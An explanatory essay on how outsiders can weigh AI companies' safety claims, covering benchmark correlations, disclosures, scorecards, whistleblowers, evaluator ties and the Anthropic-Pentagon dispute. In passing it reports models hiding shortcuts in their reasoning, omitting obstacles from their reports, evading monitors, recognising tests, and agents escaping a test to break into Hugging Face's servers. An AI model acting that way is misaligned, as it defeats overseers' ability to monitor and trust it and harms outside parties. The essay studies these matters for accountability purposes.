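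The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. This gave each model a single ability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by ability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

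| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It doesn't discriminate when making decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
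| Sycophancy | It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the tests closely tracked general ability. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability about as strongly as math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (about 82%).

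High scores on the first three tests in the table are therefore weak evidence that a company worked on safety. The last three tests are more informative because more capable models tended to do worse on them. A company whose scores on these tests improve as its models become more capable has probably made a deliberate effort to raise them.

The formula used to score a test can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 96% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another measure that leaves accuracy out had a correlation of only 20%. Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results from one part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison.

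These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and may be quite different for current ones. The paper recommended reporting each new safety test's correlation with ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of safety tests had grown, but that work on responsible AI was not keeping up with deployment.

Another link between ability and safety scores has become important because capable models can often tell when someone is testing them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test would get a high score without being any safer.

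### Are admissions credible because they hurt?

A company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, so outsiders can usually believe that a flaw it admits is at least as bad as it says. The admission is less clear as evidence of the company's intentions, because that depends on whether a company that didn't care about safety would have kept quiet.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training mistake. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehavior. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this written reasoning. The model partly learned to hide shortcuts instead of avoiding them. It discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

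Outsiders would almost certainly never have found out about the mistake otherwise, so Google's admission is better evidence of openness than admitting something that was about to leak. But the admission probably didn't hurt Google much. The mistake illustrated well why Google has a policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and researchers elsewhere could learn from it.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Businesses that rely on the models would care about this, so admitting it may have cost OpenAI some sales. But customers would probably have noticed the problem themselves, and OpenAI announced a partial fix at the same time.

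The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes two worse findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings give readers a reason to doubt the model's good results elsewhere in the card. Publishing these findings probably wouldn't help OpenAI sell anything, so they are better evidence of openness than the missing files.

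Companies can also limit the damage from bad news by putting it where fewer people will read it. Milgrom found that a salesman will report the most favorable facts to a buyer who can take in only a few. Most people read a launch announcement and not the system card, the long document behind it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Transformer, an AI news site, found in the system card that the model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. In this case the press made up for the placement, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put the bad news in its headline.

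An indifferent company might publish such findings because it expects outside testers to report them anyway, fears breaking the law on misleading statements, or hopes that small admissions will make its larger denials more believable. An admission is therefore usually only modest evidence of good intentions. But it would be a mistake to think worse of OpenAI than of a competitor that published nothing, because the competitor's model may have the same flaws. Companies will learn to disclose less if admitting flaws brings them worse press than staying silent.

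### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

Some admissions about a model's dangers also help to sell it. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software (quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). A security firm might well pay extra for that ability, though nobody would pay extra for a model that evades its monitors. The warning also brought publicity. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes how the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman put off writing about a war with Iran to tell millions of readers about the model.

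People who call the warning marketing may mean that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do, or that it publicized real abilities for profit. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, makes the first charge and calls the security story "ALL marketing and basically no evidence". Its best argument is about a demonstration attack on the Firefox browser. Mythos attacked only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally stops a successful attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. It also started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found.

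The demonstration therefore showed that Mythos could turn known flaws into attacks, but not that it could find new ones or take over an ordinary user's computer. However, the blogger learned about these limits from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and a company that wanted to deceive its readers would have left them out. One weak demonstration also doesn't show that the other evidence was weak.

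Outsiders can test the charge of exaggeration in several ways:

- **Ask the people who maintain the software.** They can confirm whether the flaws that a model reported were real, serious and previously unknown. This is the most direct check, and the maintainers have no stake in selling the model.
- **Look for tests by people with nothing to sell.** Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage work it was given. That bears on how the model behaves, though, and only a test of its hacking could confirm the abilities in Anthropic's warning.
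- **See whether competitors' models can do the same.** Five months later, GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in OpenAI's own framework, The Next Web reports. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had made up a similar ability, but OpenAI had the same reason to boast.

Confirmation from these sources would show that the warning was true, but a company can issue a true warning for profit. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence of its motives. When it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, it added filters that refused some requests and passed others to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 as a result. On one programming test, the weaker model took over every time.

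The filters stopped customers and reviewers from using the model's abilities, even when they were paying for access. A company that only wanted to advertise those abilities would be unlikely to do this, which counts against the theory that the warning was purely marketing. But fear of blame could explain the filters and the decision to withhold Mythos Preview equally well. The filters also made it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims about the model.

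### How to read a scorecard

Few people have time to read every system card, so many rely on scorecards. The Future of Life Institute based its July 2026 grades on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest average mark from the experts, 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI received 2.28 (C), and Mistral received the lowest mark, 0.33 (F).

Scores are more informative than letter grades or ranks. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but its score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth, which had been just 0.07 points apart. xAI's score changed much more, falling from 1.17 to 0.65. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, so small changes may not mean anything.

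An average can also hide the result that matters most to a particular reader. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company scored higher in that area, although the institute's own summary gives the highest mark as C−.

The graders couldn't see inside the companies, so a company that does good work without telling anyone may score no better than one that does none. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing itself. The graders' individual marks are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of high and low marks. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the autumn's calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's training delay.

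The institute advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", for instance by publishing a policy on whistleblowers. This advice may lead to useful changes, but a company that doesn't care about safety could follow it as easily as one that does. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if safety became expensive.

A scorecard is useful for showing which companies are silent about something that others disclose. The institute told four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full safety framework. Because there are four, a missing framework is weaker evidence against each of them than if only one company lacked it. Three of the four are Chinese, and the institute thinks their ratings largely reflect China's regulations. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, but the institute says its leaders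 consistently play down the most serious risks. People who don't take a danger seriously are unlikely to write a plan for it, so Mistral's silence is better evidence of indifference than of hidden test results.

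## Weighing what employees, former employees and outside evaluators say

Some employees at an AI company know things that a scorecard misses, such as which tests the company skipped, who asked for a delay and who overruled them. Insiders who talked are the only reason outsiders know about Sutskever's 52-page document on Altman and the computing power that OpenAI's safety team reportedly didn't get.

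### What distorts insiders' testimony

Most employees have a financial reason to stay silent, because their shares lose value if the public stops trusting the company. Some have also signed contracts that forbid criticism. Loyalty has a similar effect. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue work he loved. People who leave on bad terms are tempted to criticize, because their reputation benefits if the public thinks their old employer was reckless.

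Even if everyone tells the truth, outsiders will overestimate discontent if they talk only to former employees and underestimate it if they talk only to current ones, because people who object are more likely to leave. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it is reckless. Within a year, half of those 30 leave, as do a tenth of the other 70. Of the 22 who left, 15 (68%) think the company is reckless, compared with 15 of the 78 who stayed (19%).

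Four questions help an outsider decide how much weight to give an insider's statement:

- What could this person have seen? A researcher who trains models knows what colleagues say at lunch, but may never have attended a meeting about a release date.
- What did speaking cost? As with a company's sacrifices, the useful comparison is with someone who has worse motives. A person who only wanted attention might not have given up the same money.
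- Does anyone confirm it independently? A dated document is better than a friend who heard the same story.
- What does the company reply? A specific denial is informative because evidence could prove it false, while almost any company would say that it takes safety seriously.

The answers may differ between parts of a statement, because people often mix what they saw with what they believe and what they expect to happen.

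### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude people from the sales in which staff turned their shares into cash. In two cases that the journalist Kelsey Piper examined for Vox, employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

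The terms came out after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 without signing. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Piper published the terms on May 17. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Days later, Piper published company documents, one of them signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The documents prove that the threat was official policy, but not that Altman lied, because executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause.

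OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism, and it removed the ban from its standard exit papers. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had also required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected such disclosures.

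The agreements had made former employees' silence misleading. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careless about safety. Ten people leave, and none of them criticizes it. If each had a 20% chance of criticizing a careless company and no chance of criticizing a careful one, their silence should lower the estimate to 10%. If a gag clause cuts that 20% chance to 1%, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Before May 2024, outsiders didn't know which calculation applied to OpenAI.

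In July 2024, after Habryka raised the matter publicly, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some of the company's severance agreements had also banned criticism. He said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's clauses came with severance pay, whereas OpenAI's put people at risk of losing shares they had already earned.

### What protects a whistleblower now

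Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

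The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, not those who train models. It doesn't protect statements to journalists, private evaluators or the public, including posts on social media.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government, and federal law protects those who report securities fraud. In large cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects. These securities rules matter more for Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public, because a false statement about safety could mislead investors. But most of these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model too fast may be legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect people who report serious AI dangers even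 if the company has broken no law.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. Anthropic disclosed less severe break-ins by its models around the same time. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

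Coxon had seen less of Anthropic than many readers probably assumed. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to "3 years of working at the lab", but those years include his time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His statement that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners was a forecast. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure the companies are under.

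His testimony is therefore almost no evidence of hidden misconduct at Anthropic. It is much better evidence of what his colleagues believe, which anyone can learn by working at a laboratory for four months. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt".

Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares to speak out when he did. Employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left two months short. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited, kept the shares and posted the same message. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which would give him a reason to attack Anthropic alone, but he attacked both companies.

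Huamani reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. But researchers in this field read the same papers and often know each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the fear is common among insiders than that it is correct.

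Security experts interpreted the same break-ins differently. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*) that the break-ins were generally security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, blaming them mainly on mistakes in how it ran the tests. After it found another in September, it put more emphasis on the models' reckless reasoning, which gives Coxon some support.

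### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson knew OpenAI far better than Coxon knew Anthropic. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's culture was broken and that its rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

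Part of Robinson's criticism concerned what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its public practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Outsiders can judge that argument without trusting him, and the Hugging Face break-in supports it.

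Outsiders do have to rely on his account of how little time there was for care. He was well placed to know, and he had a reason to say the opposite, because criticizing the process damages the reputation of reports he wrote. He probably gave up less money than Coxon in proportion to what he had earned, since many of his shares would have vested after three and a half years.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't contradict Robinson, since a company can improve its safeguards and still launch too fast. Dated drafts of the safety reports would be better evidence, especially if they showed how long his team had between receiving the final test results and the launch. Robinson repeated his charge in a second interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), but it isn't independent evidence because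 it comes from the same witness.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It didn't say what the information was.

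Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

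Both sides may be describing the same events. The researchers don't deny dealing with outsiders, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the dispute as being about how staff may work with evaluators. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces against everyone, or the rule may have been a pretext. They may also have broken a real rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if the recipient hadn't been investigating its most embarrassing incident.

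OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence about whether the charge was a pretext, because employers have legal reasons to say little about any dismissal. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it was. If OpenAI would be this vague 80% of the time after inventing a pretext and 60% of the time after a genuine breach, the estimate should rise only to 36%. The researchers' letter is also weaker evidence than a letter from current employees would have been, because the researchers had already lost their jobs and had reputations to defend.

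Better evidence exists, but the public hasn't seen it. METR knows what it received and whether it had asked for it, and OpenAI knows whether it has dismissed people who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety. Information from either could shift the odds a great deal.

The researchers' letter also said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This complaint doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Any employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside group has a reason to tell evaluators less, unless OpenAI makes clear what staff may share, so a favorable report on OpenAI from an outside evaluator now deserves a little less weight.

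### Staying, and whether it helps

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, answered Coxon the day after the resignation. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

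Any loyal employee might write praise like Hubinger's. His admission that there is no plan is more credible, because it could only embarrass a company that was about to file for a share sale. But he took less risk in making it than he would have at most companies, because Anthropic's leaders have warned of extinction themselves.

Joe Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, vouches for his sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone could make money from language models. That answers the charge that Hubinger is exaggerating to promote the product, but it doesn't show that the 10% figure is accurate, because nobody has a record of similar events to check it against.

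Hubinger's statement is also evidence about Anthropic's intentions. The company was still building more capable models although Hubinger, who was responsible for this research, saw no plan for controlling the most powerful ones, so the lack of a plan had not made it stop. Employees' assurances about what would make it stop are less reliable. Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, but Anthropic later dropped them.

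Bengio urges people like Hubinger to leave. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns them about the motivated reasoning he once fell into. Bengio has a stake in their decision. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI designed to be safe, and he says it lacks "people like you".

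Bengio acknowledges that staying has advantages, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Current employees can also put pressure on the company by threatening to leave, which is how OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023. Benton describes a fear among safety researchers that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave.

The argument for staying depends largely on whether the people who stay ever change a decision. Outsiders could look for releases that a company delayed or altered because its safety staff objected. If years pass without an example, that argument becomes much weaker. But if every worried researcher took Bengio's advice, outsiders would have many well-informed witnesses in the first months, whose knowledge would soon go out of date, and the employees who remained would be less likely to see anything wrong.

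### Do METR's ties make its findings worthless?

Benton left Anthropic to join METR, which he hopes will show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Critics would count his move as evidence that METR isn't independent.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project of a research group Christiano founded. METR says on its website that it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

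Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Olson reports that skeptics cite many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and think these would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

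The problem extends beyond METR, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between these organizations and the companies, and how many of the groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that also has close links to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's published standard for independence overlooks recent jobs at the company under evaluation and pending job offers from it, and allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access if it writes a harsh report.

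Payment creates another kind of tie between an evaluator and a company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. There is good evidence for that view from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for one pollutant, when 59% were. The researchers then ran an experiment in which some auditors got their assignments at random, drew their pay from a common pool and faced spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit.

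How much to discount a finding because of an evaluator's ties to the company depends on what the evaluator found. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. An independent evaluator would criticize 80% of flawed models and mistakenly criticize 10% of sound ones. An evaluator with friends at the company would get the same results but withhold half of its criticisms.

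| Evaluator | Clears a flawed model | Clears a sound model | Chance of a flaw after it clears the model | Chance of a flaw after it criticizes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| Has friends at the company | 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |

The friendly evaluator's approval is much weaker evidence than an independent evaluator's, but its criticism is just as strong, because it suppresses correct and mistaken criticisms at the same rate. If it reported only the worst problems, its criticism would be stronger evidence than the independent evaluator's.

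An evaluator's criticism of a company deserves less weight when the evaluator has friends at a rival. For example, an outsider who thinks METR is close to Anthropic should be more cautious about METR's criticism of OpenAI than about its criticism of Anthropic. But METR has links to both companies, and OpenAI chose it for the Hugging Face investigation.

Even a perfectly impartial evaluator would face problems of access and authority. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority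 it has given. Readers should therefore check whether METR's reports state what Anthropic required METR to remove and whether the removals affected the conclusion.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. If METR publishes a test that a government institute or a competitor can run for itself, the friendships of METR's staff matter much less. Those friendships matter most for conclusions drawn from internal messages and interviews, which only the six people inside the company have seen.

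## Worked case: was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon staged?

In 2026, two lawsuits made public months of private emails between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Outsiders rarely see what a company and its opponent wrote to each other before their dispute became news. They can use these emails to test the common suspicion that Anthropic staged its best-known stand on principle.

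### From the Maduro raid to the appeals court

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

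On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the raid with Palantir, a military software contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

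Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

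Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

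| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the punishments | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
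| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings conflict mainly over the government's motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the broader law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

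On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

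### What the critics suspected

Jack Poulson, an independent journalist who left Google in protest over its work on a censored search engine for China, suspects the feud was a calculated marketing strategy. *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, in The American Conservative, presents his case. Anthropic's reputation for ethics distinguishes it from OpenAI, so a public fight about ethics is excellent advertising. Yet its staff attended a closed meeting with CIA officials in 2023, it hired a Palantir veteran to sell to the government, and Claude runs inside Palantir's Maven targeting system. On this view, Anthropic loses little military business by setting the two limits, and they let its employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles".

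George Landrith, who runs a conservative policy institute, made a different argument in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*. He wrote that Anthropic was demanding protections it already had, since mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and Pentagon policy disavows weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic came out of the dispute with soaring downloads and excited talk of a share sale, which he called a "branding coup".

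Neither man claims that the two sides arranged the dispute. Poulson's theory is that Anthropic provoked it, or at least exploited it. Landrith mainly accuses the company of exploiting it. He had also led a letter urging Hegseth to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which would have made little sense if he thought Hegseth was helping to stage the dispute.

Poulson's evidence shows that Anthropic is willing to work with the military and intelligence agencies. That undermines any image of the company as pacifist, but it is compatible with a sincere objection to two particular uses. In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and objected only to a narrow set of cases.

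The emails count against the theory that Anthropic provoked the quarrel. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued in private, much as he did in public, that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic was also defending limits that the Pentagon had accepted for two years, whereas a company that wanted a fight would probably have made a new demand that it expected the Pentagon to reject.

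On the other hand, Amodei published a long essay in January that discussed AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave The New York Times an interview on the subject on February 12. Both made a quiet compromise harder. They are consistent with Anthropic being willing to argue in public, perhaps because it expected to win more support that way.

If the limits only repeated existing law and policy, as Landrith claims, the Pentagon's refusal needs explaining, because it would have given up little by agreeing to them. The limits were also purely contractual, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do or shut Claude off. The Pentagon's supporters say the real issue was control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The two sides could sincerely disagree about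 who should decide how the military uses Claude, even if the Pentagon had no plans for either of the uses the limits covered.

### Could the two sides have arranged it?

The court record contains better evidence for the view that the quarrel was staged than either article does. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a threat, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Amodei and senior White House officials had friendly talks about working together on Claude Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

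Lin also found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. She concluded that the government had been negotiating in private while making a public example of the company. That would explain the email without any secret agreement.

Staging the dispute would have required Amodei and Michael to fake three months of private negotiation and Hegseth to join in. The plotters would also have needed either Trump's cooperation or some way to predict his order. Such a plot might involve only five or six people, so the lack of a leak is weak evidence against it.

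If the dispute was staged, the lawsuits gave participants a stronger reason to reveal it. Once Lin had ruled that the government illegally retaliated against Anthropic, officials could have ruined the company's case by proving that it had agreed to the punishment. Anthropic had a similar reason to expose the Pentagon after losing in September. But by then either side would have had to admit deceiving federal courts, so coming forward would have been easiest in the first few days.

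People outside the plot could have exposed it without that risk. OpenAI could have used it to discredit a rival, and the president's opponents in Congress could have used it to embarrass him. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November would have had grounds to sue the company for hiding the deal. But they could have acted only on evidence that reached them, so their silence is weaker evidence against a staged dispute than the participants' silence.

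It is also unclear why the Pentagon would have agreed to stage the dispute. The punishment led to a humiliating ruling on free speech and meant replacing a model that Hegseth admired, though it might also have frightened other suppliers into accepting the Pentagon's terms. If the Pentagon had only wanted stricter terms, it could have stopped buying Claude, which both Lin and Anthropic accepted it was free to do.

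The Pentagon also carried out its threats, which is hard to explain if they were for show. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order. A month later, Lin's injunction blocked much of the punishment, but the Pentagon continued where it could. In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The emails Lin describes show the two men arguing over contract terms and complaining about "noise" in the press, rather than planning what each would say in public.

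### What the stand cost and what it earned

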